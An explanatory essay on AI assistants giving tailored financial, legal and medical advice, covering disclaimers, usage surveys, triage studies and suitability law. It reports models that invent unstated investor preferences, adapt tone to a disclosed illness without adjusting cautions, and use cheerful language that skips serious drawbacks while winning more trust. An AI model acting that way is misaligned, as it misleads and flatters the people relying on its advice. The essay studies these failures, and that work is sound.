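# Tailored financial, legal and medical advice from AI assistants, and what disclaimers can and cannot do

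## Tailored advice, disclaimers and the people who rely on them

General-purpose AI assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, answer questions on any subject, and people ask them about their own savings, symptoms and disputes with landlords and employers. A person who answers such questions for a living usually needs a licence and owes the client certain duties. The assistants hold no licence, and their answers often come with a disclaimer, meaning any statement that limits what an answer claims to be or what the assistant's provider accepts responsibility for.

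Suppose someone asks an assistant, "Should I move my savings into shares?" The assistant could reply with general information, which holds for more or less everybody and would be the same for anyone who asked. It could say that shares can gain more than a savings account pays but can also fall. It could also include published guidance. *Should I Save Or Invest My Money?*, from the wellbeing site Healthwell, recommends keeping at least three months' living expenses in an instant-access account and investing only money that you will not need for the next five years. *Is it the right investment for you?*, from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, recommends paying off short-term debt before investing.

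Suppose the asker has £20,000 in savings, spends £2,000 a month, owes £3,000 on a credit card and hopes to buy a flat in eighteen months. Under the same rules, £3,000 clears the card and £6,000 stays in savings for emergencies. The other £11,000 is her deposit, which a bad year for shares could shrink just before she needs it, so the answer is no. A second asker has the same savings and spending, but no debts and no need for the money in the next fifteen years. He keeps £6,000 back and could put up to £14,000 into a broad share fund, if he can sit through a large fall without selling.

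Those two answers are tailored advice: a recommendation about what one person should do, based on that person's circumstances. The same rules about debt and emergency funds led to opposite conclusions. Tailoring also creates a new way to be wrong, which is to miss a relevant circumstance. If the first asker never mentions the flat, and the assistant never asks, it will probably tell her to invest the £11,000. That would be bad advice even if everything the answer said about shares were true, and her enthusiasm for risk would not make it suitable. *One Size Fits None* (2026), a study of investment advice from language models, describes suitability standards in finance as covering a client's capacity to take risk (resources, time horizon, need for ready cash) as well as the willingness to take it.

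Moving from guidance to advice also changes what the provider is responsible for. *Advice and guidance*, a page from the Money and Pensions Service, a UK public body, distinguishes guidance, which suggests what you could do, from advice, which recommends what you should do. A provider of guidance is responsible for the accuracy of the information but not for the decision someone makes with it, while a provider of advice is also responsible for the suitability of the recommendation. The legal tests for regulated advice have more parts than this. There is some middle ground, since guidance in this sense may help a person "narrow down" the choices, which is hard to do without knowing anything about the person.

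Assistants give more than general advice. In *AI Financial Advice* (2026), survey respondents wrote their own money questions for a language model. Fewer than 3% of them named a particular listed investment, yet Vanguard products appeared in 7% of the answers and iShares in 3.4%. Naming a product does not by itself make an answer tailored, because an assistant could send everybody to the same Vanguard fund. These answers also show signs of good but standard advice, since 84% of them mentioned ready cash, typically an emergency fund, when only 6% of respondents had.

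### Why finance, law and medicine need licences

The usual case for licensing advisers starts from clients' inability to judge what they are buying. Someone who could tell good advice on a pension transfer from bad would have little need for it. Outcomes are a poor guide to the quality of advice, because a portfolio can fall after sound advice and rise after reckless advice, many rashes clear up whatever the doctor prescribes, and a litigant who loses rarely learns whether another lawyer would have won. Economists call such services credence goods. In other markets, customers find out by trying and go elsewhere next time, but trying out an adviser can do lasting harm. A missed filing deadline can end a legal claim for good, a tumour grows while the patient waits, and someone who sells after a crash at 66 has few earning years left to make up the loss. So the state, or a professional body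 with powers from the state, tests advisers in advance and can later discipline or expel them.

The same gap in knowledge is also the best argument for the chatbots. ITPro's *FCA recommends expanded powers to boost financial services AI regulation* quotes Sheldon Mills, the FCA executive director who wrote its 2026 review of AI in retail finance, calling AI a chance to close the "information asymmetries and frictions" behind poor financial decisions. An assistant that explains a pension transfer well helps the client judge the human adviser, though it is less clear that it helps the client judge the assistant itself.

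### Four kinds of disclaimer

*The Transparency Trap* (2026), an exploratory study of AI disclaimers, says they are meant to manage expectations and reduce over-reliance (following advice that is wrong). This description fits some disclaimers better than others. The term "disclaimer" covers at least four different things, and evidence about one often doesn't apply to the others.

A statement of status, such as "I am an AI, not a doctor", identifies who or what is speaking. It is meant to correct the impression that a fluent, confident answer comes from somebody with a qualification. Its weakness is that the reader has to understand what is being denied. British financial firms had this problem well before chatbots. *Consumer explanations of "advice" and "guidance"* (2017), a report by the Financial Advice Working Group for the Treasury and the FCA, found that firms often explained guidance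 in negative terms such as "this is not advice", while many consumers in its focus groups had the meanings of the two words reversed. One participant thought guidance was the more controlled of the two, and advice was something "you can very much take or leave". That person might treat "this is not financial advice" as a reason to take the answer more seriously. Understanding improved a good deal when people saw short explanations of what each service does, especially side by side.

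An error warning such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" concerns accuracy, whatever the subject, and is meant to make the user check. OpenAI's help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* gives a longer version, warning that ChatGPT can sound confident when it is wrong and can invent quotations and studies, and asking users to verify important information from reliable sources. This is sensible, but it only warns about false statements. The woman with the £11,000 deposit could check every sentence of her answer against the FCA's website, find them all correct, and still lose part of the money for her flat.

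A referral, such as "Speak to a solicitor", sends the user to someone else. It is the only one of the four that gives the user something to do next, and it can do real good if the user can reach and afford that next step. But it may contain no admission about the answer before it, which is why *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) does not count "consult your physician" as a disclaimer.

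A liability clause protects the provider, and it sits in the terms of use, where few people will see it when they ask a medical or legal question. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), in the version for users outside the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area, has the user agree that any use of the output is at their "sole risk" and that they will not rely on it as a substitute for professional advice. It also caps OpenAI's total liability at $100 or the amount the user paid in the previous twelve months, whichever is greater, so the cap for someone on the free version is $100. The clause applies only as far as local law allows, so it may not be fully enforceable. Brenda Leong, of the law firm ZwillGen, said OpenAI's terms on legal and medical advice aimed to "overtly shift as much responsibility to the user" as possible, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability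 Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*. The wording about professional advice resembles a statement of status, but it does not inform users who never open the terms.

Statements of status have become less common, but assistants still send people to doctors. Sharma and her co-authors put 500 medical questions to successive generations of models and found that statements of status fell from 26.3% of answers in 2022 (a figure from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo) to 0.97% in 2025. For *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), Flathers, Noorily and colleagues wrote up 19 mental health cases from the standpoint of a clinician, a relative and the person affected, and collected 35,055 answers from 41 models. Of these answers, 85% included a referral and 11% included a statement of status. The referral rate was 95% when the asker was a relative or the person affected.

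The 11% is an average over very different models, so it should not be read as a recovery from 0.97%: 21 of the 41 models gave a statement of status in fewer than 2% of answers, and one, Qwen 3.5 Plus, did so in 91%. The wording of the questions and the method of counting also seem to matter a great deal. In Sharma's data, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave a statement of status in 80.7% of its mental health answers, but in the newer audit its rate was between 4% and 24%, depending on who was asking. The gap between referrals and statements of status is more reliable, because both were measured in the same audit. An AI judge classified the answers, and in a checked sample it found referrals in 85% where human coders, who often disagreed with each other about what counts as a referral, found them in 74%, but the gap remains at either figure. Neither study could have detected an error warning in the footer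 of a chat window, because both reached the models through developer interfaces rather than the apps the public uses.

### Who asks, and what they think protects them

*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 people in June 2026, found that 34% of American adults use chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes. A quarter of adults use them to work out what is causing their symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor. If assistants recommend a professional as routinely for a sore knee as the models in the mental health audit did for their cases, the recommendation hardly helps that 15% decide.

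The best recent figure for law is British. *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*, by the legal charity JUSTICE, working with the Administrative Fairness Lab, reports a survey of 3,287 people. Of the 1,428 who had had a legal dispute in the past two years, 233 (16.3%) had used a chatbot for help with it. Only 6% of those 233 had used nothing else. However, they were less likely to have sought a solicitor's advice than people who hadn't used a chatbot (33.9% against 44.6%). The survey cannot show whether the chatbot replaced a solicitor or these people would never have hired one. Many of the questions called for tailored advice. JUSTICE's *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* (2026) includes one from a tenant whose landlord was claiming the whole deposit and who wanted to know what to do. Another user told the chatbot to "act as a senior UK family law solicitor",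 which more or less asks it not to say that it isn't one.

*Some US adults are using AI for financial guidance* (Morga, 2026), an Associated Press report, cites a Gallup poll in which about one in five Americans who had looked for financial advice in the past year turned to AI, and about a third turned to a professional adviser. The most complete data come from the UK, where the polling firm Yonder surveyed 5,026 people with a bank account in April 2026 for the FCA's *AI Consumer Research*. Of those surveyed, 16% use AI for at least one personal finance task, such as budgeting or reviewing a pension. Among these users, 72% have it summarise or explain things, 61% have it suggest what they should do based on information they provide, and 24% upload bank statements or other personal documents. Suggestions based on the user's own information are tailored advice under the definition above, which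 means roughly one British adult in ten uses AI for tailored financial advice.

Across all respondents, 26% consider tools like ChatGPT a reliable source of financial information or advice, compared with 57% of people who already use AI for their finances.

Most people who have used AI while shopping for a financial product say they checked its advice. When Yonder asked them what they did afterwards, between 62% (credit cards) and 80% (home insurance) said they had compared the advice with other information, and between 14% and 25% said they had followed the AI's suggestion. The FCA's slides present this as good news, and it may be. But the figures are self-reported by 630 people, fewer for any one product, and saying they checked makes respondents look careful. People could also choose more than one answer, so the two groups overlap. Someone who glanced at a comparison site and then bought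 what the assistant had proposed could honestly report a comparison. The survey doesn't measure reliance, meaning how far the AI's answer changed what people did.

The survey also asked what people could do if something went wrong after they took investment advice from a general-purpose assistant. Only 40% knew that they would have no formal recourse, meaning no set route to complain and obtain compensation. Another 39% said they did not know, and 21% chose at least one route that does not exist in this case: a right to have the firm consider the complaint fairly, or an appeal to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between consumers and financial firms. People who use AI for their finances were right about as often as everyone else, at 39%, but only 20% of them said "don't know" and 41% chose a route that does not exist. Using an assistant may lead people to believe they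 are protected, or people who already believe this may be more willing to use one.

The FCA found much the same among younger investors. Its *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* reports a survey of 24 July 2026 with 666 people aged 18 to 40 who own investments or would consider buying some within a year. Of these, 44% wrongly thought that AI-generated financial information is regulated (general-purpose chatbots fall outside the FCA's rules), and 32% wrongly expected compensation from the Ombudsman or the Financial Services Compensation Scheme if the advice went wrong. Yet 73% knew that AI can give inaccurate information, and 86% understood that they should check its sources. So most of this group already know what an error warning would tell them. Many are mistaken about who pays when the advice is bad, which a warning like "ChatGPT can make mistakes" does not address.

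## What a tailored answer needs, and how well assistants give one

How much these mistaken beliefs harm people depends on how often the advice is bad. A tailored answer can go wrong at any of several steps, even when the assistant has excellent medical or financial knowledge. The user describes a problem, and the assistant may or may not ask for missing information. It may add facts from memory or from connected records. Then it recommends something, and the user interprets the recommendation and decides what to do.

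### What the user leaves out and what the assistant asks

Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, give the example of a patient who types "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisning". When they sent this message to ChatGPT (GPT-5.5 instant) in July 2026, the reply suggested small sips of water, bland food and rest. It then listed signs that call for urgent care and ended with four questions, one of them about age and major medical conditions. A patient who stopped reading after the advice on food and rest might try to sleep it off. One who reached the questions might answer that they have a "sugar problem", skipped an insulin shot and are breathing strangely. Those facts point to possible diabetic ketoacidosis, an emergency in which the blood turns acidic for lack of insulin.

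The same researchers wrote four cases of this kind and ran them on OpenAI's chat-latest, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Nine of the 12 first replies gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. Eight of the 12 included at least three questions relevant to urgency, but often in the same message as the advice. In the vomiting case, none of the three models' first replies included a question about long-term illness or regular medication.

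The exception was a patient who wrote "chest hurt", to whom all three models replied first with warning signs and questions. So the models asked first when the opening message sounded dangerous, which doesn't help much if the patient doesn't know they are in danger. The demonstration was small, with four hand-picked cases and one run of each. Some early advice is also harmless, and the models corrected most of the patients' unsafe plans once the patients mentioned them. The models were able to ask before advising, since a short instruction to do so removed the early advice in all 12 combinations of case and model.

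Doctors rely heavily on this kind of questioning. In a 1975 study that Hua and colleagues cite, doctors' diagnoses from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final diagnosis for 66 of 80 new outpatients. Interviewing seems to be where models lag. In *MentalHospital* (2026), a test of 12 models in simulated psychiatric consultations, the best models scored above human experts for diagnostic rigour (3.14 against 2.54) and appropriate treatment (3.48 against 2.96), but below them for interviewing (3.72 against 4.25). On the test's objective measures, even medical trainees beat Baichuan-M2, the strongest of the specialised medical models, by 27 percentage points on average.

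A financial adviser has to find out what clients want, even though they may not know the financial vocabulary. *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which participants played investors described in a short written story. Llama-3.1 8B, a small model even then, interviewed them to identify three investment preferences. The model identified 70% of the preferences, while a human expert doing the same interviews identified 85%. The model came close to the expert for a growth investor and a cautious one. For a risk-taking investor, it identified 53%, compared with 89% for the expert and 50% expected from guessing.

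Both the participants and Llama caused the errors. Some participants confused growth shares (shares in companies that investors expect to expand fast) with value shares (shares that look cheap for what the company earns or owns). Others contradicted themselves, for instance by asking for companies that sell non-essential goods and also hold steady in a downturn. A good adviser would notice the contradiction and ask about it. Llama sometimes recorded preferences that participants had never expressed.

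These errors led to worse decisions. After the interview, participants discussed four companies with the adviser and ranked them. The researchers compared each ranking with an expert's, on a scale from 1 (the same order) through 0 (no relation) to -1 (the reverse order). The rankings scored 0.11 when the adviser had no information about the investor, 0.48 when it had captured more than half of the investor's preferences, and -0.23 when it had captured half or fewer. A wrong profile was therefore worse than none, because it steered people towards unsuitable shares. Only 29 people took part in this comparison, so the exact figures are uncertain.

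Even a perfect interview of this kind would have left a lot out, because the preferences concerned things like industry, dividends and style of share. Someone who needed her money for a flat in eighteen months could have answered every question accurately and still ended up with shares. The regulated version of this interview covers much more.

Legal questions have the same problem. The tenant in JUSTICE's survey whose landlord was claiming the whole deposit might not think to mention whether the landlord had put it in a protection scheme. In England, a landlord who failed to do so may owe the tenant up to three times the deposit's value.

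### The same answer for different people

Researchers can measure how much a missing fact matters by keeping the answer fixed and changing the person who receives it. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to health and money questions that contained no personal details. Another model, OpenAI's o3, scored the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for a particular user with a profile of 14 facts such as income and debts. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice wrote the profiles.

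For the generic user, the answers scored about 5, which the scale labels "safe". For highly vulnerable users, who had several problems at once, such as low income, chronic illness and isolation, the same answers scored about 3, or "somewhat unsafe". This drop occurred with all three models and in both subjects. For users with few vulnerabilities, the score stayed at 5 or rose to 6. An average over all users would therefore make the answers look safer than they were for highly vulnerable users.

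To account for users who mention their circumstances, the researchers added one, three or five facts to each question and collected new answers. With five facts, the score for highly vulnerable users rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the score for a generic user. It isn't clear how much of the remaining gap comes from the nine facts still missing and how much from models making poor use of relevant facts they had.

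One result is more encouraging. The researchers asked regular users of language models which facts they would be most likely to mention, and asked professionals which facts mattered most. On average, the two top-five lists shared 4.5 facts for health questions and 3.75 for financial ones, while two random sets of five from the 14 facts would share about 1.8. But the users were ranking facts they had been given. The patient with the "sugar problem" had no such list, and recognising a relevant fact is easier than thinking of it unprompted while ill.

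No human experts checked the o3 scores, and the researchers put more weight on the direction of the effect than on its size. The direction seems plausible because standard advice can harm a vulnerable person in more ways.

### Memory and connected records

If answers fall short because users leave out information, an assistant that remembers earlier conversations should do better. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) studied this in real use in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* They paid 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their full chat histories, which contained 15,555 conversations about health between December 2022 and February 2026. Models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2 had written the answers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored them on the seven-point scale that Kempermann and her co-authors had used.

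When conversations were scored in isolation, 21% to 26% of them in each country contained at least one answer with a score of 3 or lower, which the researchers count as high-risk. In 5,657 conversations, the user had already revealed something relevant in an earlier chat. When Gemini scored these again with a profile built from the earlier chats, about a quarter of those that had looked low-risk became high-risk, while only 6% to 10% of the high-risk ones became low-risk.

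The high-risk share rose most for fitness advice, by 26 to 30 percentage points, although fitness had looked like one of the safest subjects. Fasting and heavy lifting are fine for most adults but can be dangerous for someone with an ulcer, recent surgery or an eating disorder.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that in the risky cases they examined, the user had usually already disclosed the crucial fact, in the same conversation or an earlier one. They report that ChatGPT adapted its tone and content to the information it had about the person, but not its cautions. This could mislead users, because an answer that mentions your operation, for example, sounds as if it has taken it into account.

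The one-in-four figure is closer to what an assistant with a perfect memory could have caught than to what ChatGPT's memory feature missed. The profiles contained everything relevant from a user's earlier chats, whether or not ChatGPT could see it at the time, and ChatGPT had no memory between conversations before 2024. The figure may also be too high if a judge is quicker to find danger after reading a list of someone's illnesses. The participants were paid crowdworkers, and the conversations with a usable history were already riskier than average.

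Newer models were not reliably safer in this data. The high-risk rate rose with each main version from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, then fell with GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria. The researchers can't fully separate the effect of the model from the effect of the period in which people used it. They suggest, as one possible explanation, that newer models refuse less and answer more, which would produce more risky answers even if each model were more capable than the last.

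Connected records are a more direct way to fill the gaps. ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, lets US users connect their medical records, according to Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies*. Users can also link wearable devices and upload lab results, according to Mount Sinai, the New York health system. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) allows a partial test of whether such data help, because each case has two versions, one with test results and vital signs and one with only symptoms and history. The researchers typed the data into the message and did not connect an account. Their study log lists the underlying model as GPT-5-mini thinking.

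The medical data helped a great deal overall. For problems that a patient could safely watch at home, ChatGPT Health gave the right recommendation in 66% of runs with the data and 5% without it. In the other runs it recommended more care than necessary. But it did worse with the data in some serious cases. It recognised the urgency of a diabetic ketoacidosis case in all 16 runs from the symptoms alone. When it was also given blood results, in 5 of 16 runs it instead recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and several of its explanations called other readings in the same results reassuring. In a case of suicidal thoughts with an identified method, its crisis message appeared in all 16 runs without medical data and in none of the 16 with it. Another suicide case showed the opposite pattern, so the message seems to be erratic more than suppressed by the data.

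Financial records are incomplete in a different way. A bank statement might show that the woman with £20,000 has credit card debt, but it would not show that she plans to buy a flat.

### Whether the recommendation is right

A study by Ramaswamy and his co-authors became widely known for finding that ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies. The figure is correct but easy to misread, because it comes from 64 responses about only two conditions. For a worsening asthma attack, ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within a day or two in 28 of 32 responses, when it should have sent the patient to the emergency department. It made the same mistake in 5 of 32 responses about diabetic ketoacidosis. In the same study, it sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses about stroke, severe allergic reaction, bacterial meningitis and a tear in the aorta.

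The tool handled textbook emergencies well but was much weaker on at least one that was still developing. That is better than missing half of all emergencies, but someone whose inhaler is only partly working probably needs a chatbot's opinion more than someone with an unmistakable stroke. The tool also recommended too much care in 65% of the responses about problems that needed none. In borderline cases, a comment that played down the symptoms raised the share of shifted recommendations from 3% to 13%.

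The format of the test may have produced some of these errors. The prompt required ChatGPT Health to choose one of four letters, even if it would normally ask clarifying questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same 60 written cases to GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table gives their results for the four emergency descriptions behind the 52% figure, two for asthma and two for ketoacidosis.

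| How the case was put | How the model answered | Urgency underestimated |
|---|---|---|
| Original structured prompt | One of four letters | 17% |
| Patient's own style | One of four letters | 21% |
| Patient's own style | Free text | 50% |

The models scored worst when they answered in free text. Every free-text "failure" was advice to see someone the same day, which the scoring ranked below "go to the emergency department now". In 60% of the free-text answers, the advice to seek more urgent care depended on something the patient was supposed to check or report. Whether that is bad advice depends on whether the patient follows through, which a single-message test can't measure.

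Four descriptions are too few, and the answers vary too much with the format, to give a good single figure for how often assistants miss an emergency. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), which compared models' triage advice with that of physicians, found that even strong models also changed their recommendations when the patient's text varied in ways that made no clinical difference. All the models named here now have successors, so none of these scores describes the assistants of December 2026.

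### What the user does with the answer

The best evidence on this last step is *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial led from Oxford. The researchers gave 1,298 members of the public written medical scenarios, ten in all, and asked them what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some participants used one of three language models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they would normally use.

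When given the scenarios directly, the models identified the right condition in 94.9% of them. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, as Hua and colleagues report. They did no better than the control group. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reports that people with a model chose appropriate care less often than the models did alone, and no more often than people without one.

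The models had the same medical knowledge in both test conditions, so a lack of knowledge can't explain a drop of 60 points. The problem was in the communication between the person and the model. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji lists causes on both sides: people typed incomplete descriptions or misread the replies, while the models focused too heavily on a single term or responded differently to similar symptoms. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) reports that the right medical condition often came up during the conversation, but the model failed to elicit the missing detail, or the person's final decision did not reflect that condition.

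Patients have always given doctors incomplete descriptions, and dealing with that is part of a doctor's job, so this result doesn't mean the users were at fault. A model with perfect knowledge could add only about five points to 94.9%, so nearly all the room for improvement is in asking better questions and giving answers that people can act on. Models newer than GPT-4o may well have improved at both, but the trial can't show whether they have.

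The participants were healthy people acting out written scenarios. They had no pain to describe and less reason to keep asking questions, so the 34.5% could be too low as an estimate for real patients. This affects the comparison with the control group much less, because that group was acting too. The comparison is also the more worrying result for anyone who thinks that access to a good model is enough.

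Part of the difficulty may be that one answer can suggest two different courses of action. The reply about vomiting contained home care advice, warning signs and questions, and a reader could reasonably conclude "rest" or "see someone today". *CARE-Bench* (2026), another test of triage advice for patients, treats this kind of mixed signal as a safety problem in itself. It cites a survey by the health policy organisation KFF in which 41% of people who get health information from AI said a major reason was to look things up before deciding whether to see a professional. A list of possibilities may not help them make that decision.

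A similar experiment in finance used a much cruder chatbot. *Money talks* (Ahmed, Almond and colleagues, 2025) tested savings guidance on 9,305 UK adults for the FCA. Participants played a saver who already had emergency savings, could put away £200 a month, would not need the money for a year and wanted the best interest rate on cash savings. They had to choose between four types of account, and the right one was a regular saver. One group read an ordinary web page of question-and-answer guidance, a second had the same page plus a chatbot, and a third had only the chatbot.

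With the web page, 49% chose the right account. Adding the chatbot made no real difference. With the chatbot alone, the share was 12 percentage points lower, or about 37%, partly because a quarter of that group never opened it and so saw no guidance. But even among those who opened it and clicked on at least one follow-up question, only 40% chose the right account. They understood the accounts nearly as well as the web page readers did (83% of comprehension questions right, against 85%), but were worse at matching one to the saver's situation, which is what makes advice tailored.

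Unlike ChatGPT, the chatbot in this experiment used text that a language model had written in advance, let participants pick only from three fixed questions, and could not respond to anybody's circumstances. The experiment is therefore better evidence about presenting guidance in a chat window than about AI advice. Weak explanations are probably not the cause of the result, or not the only cause. In a companion pilot, Ahmed and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write simple definitions of financial terms, and FCA staff gave more than 90% of them at least 4 out of 5. In the savings experiment, people offered the chatbot, including the group that had chosen worst, were more likely than the others to say they would use one for financial decisions in future.

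People may not be able to tell good advice from bad when they get it. Takayanagi and colleagues asked their participants to rate two advisers, one that knew their preferences and one that did not. On a seven-point scale, agreement that the adviser "understands my needs" averaged 5.72 for the first and 5.76 for the second. Only one of the seven ratings, on whether the adviser provided the necessary financial knowledge, clearly favoured the better adviser.

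A second group compared two advisers that both had the investor's preferences but differed in personality: one was extroverted and cheerful, the other conscientious and more cautious. Investors ranked the shares less well after talking to the extroverted adviser (0.12 against 0.26 on the scale from -1 to 1), which used more positive language and tended to pass over serious drawbacks. Yet they were more willing to use it again (5.46 out of 7 against 4.89), and those whose preferences both advisers had understood also felt more emotional trust in it. Many participants would therefore have chosen the worse adviser if they had gone by how the conversation felt. The comparison involved only about 30 people and one small model, so it is weak evidence about cheerful chatbots in general.

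## The suitability duty in finance, step by step

Because clients often cannot judge the advice they get, financial regulators impose a suitability duty on advisers, a legal duty to recommend only what fits a client's needs, finances and tolerance for loss. It covers most of the steps at which AI assistants go wrong, starting with the questions they fail to ask. But the duty applies only to someone who makes a recommendation in the legal sense, so its reach depends on how each country defines one.

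### When a statement becomes a recommendation

The EU and UK tests are nearly identical. The EU wording of 2006, which the UK copied into *The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 (Regulated Activities) Order 2001* (2001), covers recommendations to a person as an investor or potential investor. The UK test, in the Order's *Specified Activities* part, has two further conditions. The adviser must recommend doing something with a particular investment, such as buying, selling or holding it, and must either present this as suitable for the person or base it on the person's circumstances. Someone who knows nothing about you but tells you that a fund is right for you has therefore made a personal recommendation. Advice that goes only to the public at large does not count. According to the FCA, the medium makes no difference, although advice in periodicals and broadcasts will generally fall outside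 the test.

The word "particular" excludes a lot of advice. "You should put some of your savings into shares" names no investment, so the FCA calls it generic advice, even if the speaker has spent a week studying your finances. Telling the woman with £20,000 to clear her credit card and keep her deposit in savings is also generic advice, so it isn't a personal recommendation in law even though it is tailored to her.

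Firms without the right authorisation can say less to customers before it counts as regulated advice. In one of the FCA's examples, a firm lists investments by risk category, and customers use the descriptions to decide which category fits them. This is not a personal recommendation, but from a firm without authorisation it would probably still be regulated advice, because the list involves value judgements about the investments. The stricter treatment makes some sense, since an authorised firm already answers to the FCA for the rest of its conduct.

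US brokers have no precise test for what counts as a recommendation. *Regulation Best Interest* (2019), a guide from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US investment regulator, looks at whether a message could reasonably be viewed as a "call to action" and would reasonably influence an investor to trade a particular security or group of securities. The more closely a message is tailored to one customer, the more likely it is to count as a recommendation.

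Investment advisers, who sell advice rather than trades, come under a separate law, the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Lowe v. SEC* (1985) did much to define whom the Act covers. Christopher Lowe's convictions included misappropriating a client's money, and in 1981 the SEC revoked his company's registration as an adviser. He kept selling newsletters that recommended specific shares to buy, sell or hold. The main one had between 3,000 and 19,000 subscribers. The SEC asked the courts to stop him.

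The Supreme Court refused, because the Act excludes publishers of any "bona fide" financial publication "of general and regular circulation". The Court read the Act as aimed at people who give "personalized advice attuned to a client's concerns". Naming a share did not make the newsletters personal, because they did not address any subscriber's portfolio or needs. The Court thought the dangers of fraud and undue pressure in a personal relationship did not carry over to publications on open sale, and that Congress had wanted to avoid licensing the press. The exclusion does not cover disguised promotional material or tipsters who send out bulletins when the market moves. Three of the eight justices who took part agreed with the result but not with this reading of the Act.

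Lowe's newsletter also advertised a telephone hotline. The trial court had barred him from giving subscribers information by telephone, by individual letter or in person, and in the Supreme Court he did not contest the ban on a hotline for personalised advice. He could therefore recommend a share to 19,000 people through the newsletter, but not advise a caller on whether it suited her.

Australia divides all advice on financial products into general and personal, and puts heavier duties on anyone who gives personal advice. Advice is personal if the adviser has considered one or more of the client's "objectives, financial situation and needs", or if a reasonable person might expect the adviser to have done so.

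The High Court of Australia decided *Westpac Securities Administration Ltd v Australian Securities and Investments Commission* (2021) on the second half of that definition. Two Westpac companies phoned members of their pension funds and encouraged them to move their other pension accounts into their Westpac one. The companies' licences did not cover personal advice on these products. Each call began with a warning that everything was "general in nature" and would not take the member's personal financial needs into account. The caller then asked what the member hoped to gain, and members mentioned lower fees and easier management. One caller replied that these were the two main reasons clients liked to combine their accounts, and callers offered to arrange the transfer during the call. The campaign, run by phone and post, brought in about A$650 million between 2013 and 2016, according to Business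 News Australia's *Westpac loses High Court appeal over unfair super advice ruling*.

Both sides accepted that the callers had not considered the members' circumstances, so the question was whether a member might expect that they had. The trial judge had sided with Westpac, partly because of the opening warning, but the High Court gave the warning little weight. Callers gave it once, then immediately asked members about their own goals, and did not suggest that they get personal advice before deciding. Westpac also argued that its callers plainly knew too little to have considered anyone's situation. The judges answered that considering "one or more" matters is enough under the law, since otherwise an adviser could escape the duties by ignoring most of a client's circumstances. It also did not help Westpac that almost everyone wants lower fees, because a goal can be personal even if most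 people share it.

The judges weighed the warning along with everything else, so they did not decide that such warnings never work. A caller who repeated the warning, asked nothing about the member's goals and suggested seeing an adviser might have given only general advice. An AI assistant that opens with "this is not financial advice" and then asks about your savings does much the same as Westpac's callers, though that does not settle whether the rules apply to its provider.

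### What the adviser has to do

The UK's version of the detailed EU rules, *Assessment of suitability and appropriateness*, gives the fullest account of what a firm must do. The firm must first find out, where relevant, about the client's regular income, assets and regular financial commitments, how long the client wants to hold the investment, what it is for, and how the client feels about risk. It must also ask about the client's education and profession, which investments they know, and how often and how much they have traded. US brokers work from a similar list that adds age, tax status and the need for ready cash. The SEC's *Staff Bulletin* on care obligations also includes marital status and debts.

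The answers must be reliable too. A UK firm must ask questions that clients are likely to understand, check for obvious inaccuracies, and avoid discouraging anyone from providing information. It can rely on what clients say unless it knows, or ought to know, that the information is plainly wrong, incomplete or out of date. FINRA, the US brokers' self-regulatory body, addresses several failures seen in language models. A broker may not make assumptions about facts that a customer declines to give. Llama did something similar when it recorded preferences that investors had never expressed. If a customer's objectives conflict, the firm should clarify what the customer wants. A broker must also consider anything else the customer discloses in connection with the recommendation. ChatGPT often failed to do this when users had already mentioned an illness.

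FINRA does not require brokers to ask whether there is anything else they should know, though it says the better practice is to gather as much relevant information as possible. The woman saving for a flat might not volunteer her plan, but a broker who asked when she would need the money would probably hear about it.

Under the UK rule, a firm that does not obtain the required information "shall not recommend" anything. The EU rule is the same, and an answer from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), reprinted by Better Regulation, applies it to a client who is unwilling to disclose their finances in full. US regulators leave more to judgement. FINRA lets a broker go ahead without some facts if the broker still knows enough to have a reasonable basis for the recommendation. The SEC's staff believe that a firm should generally decline to make a recommendation until it has sufficient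 information. None of these regulators lets an adviser guess at the missing facts and add a warning. By this standard, ChatGPT should have asked the vomiting patient its questions before giving advice, rather than at the end.

Next, the adviser must understand the product's risks, rewards and costs. According to the SEC's staff, an adviser cannot simply trust the firm's list of approved investments. Recommending a product without understanding it breaks FINRA's rule, even if the product happens to suit the client.

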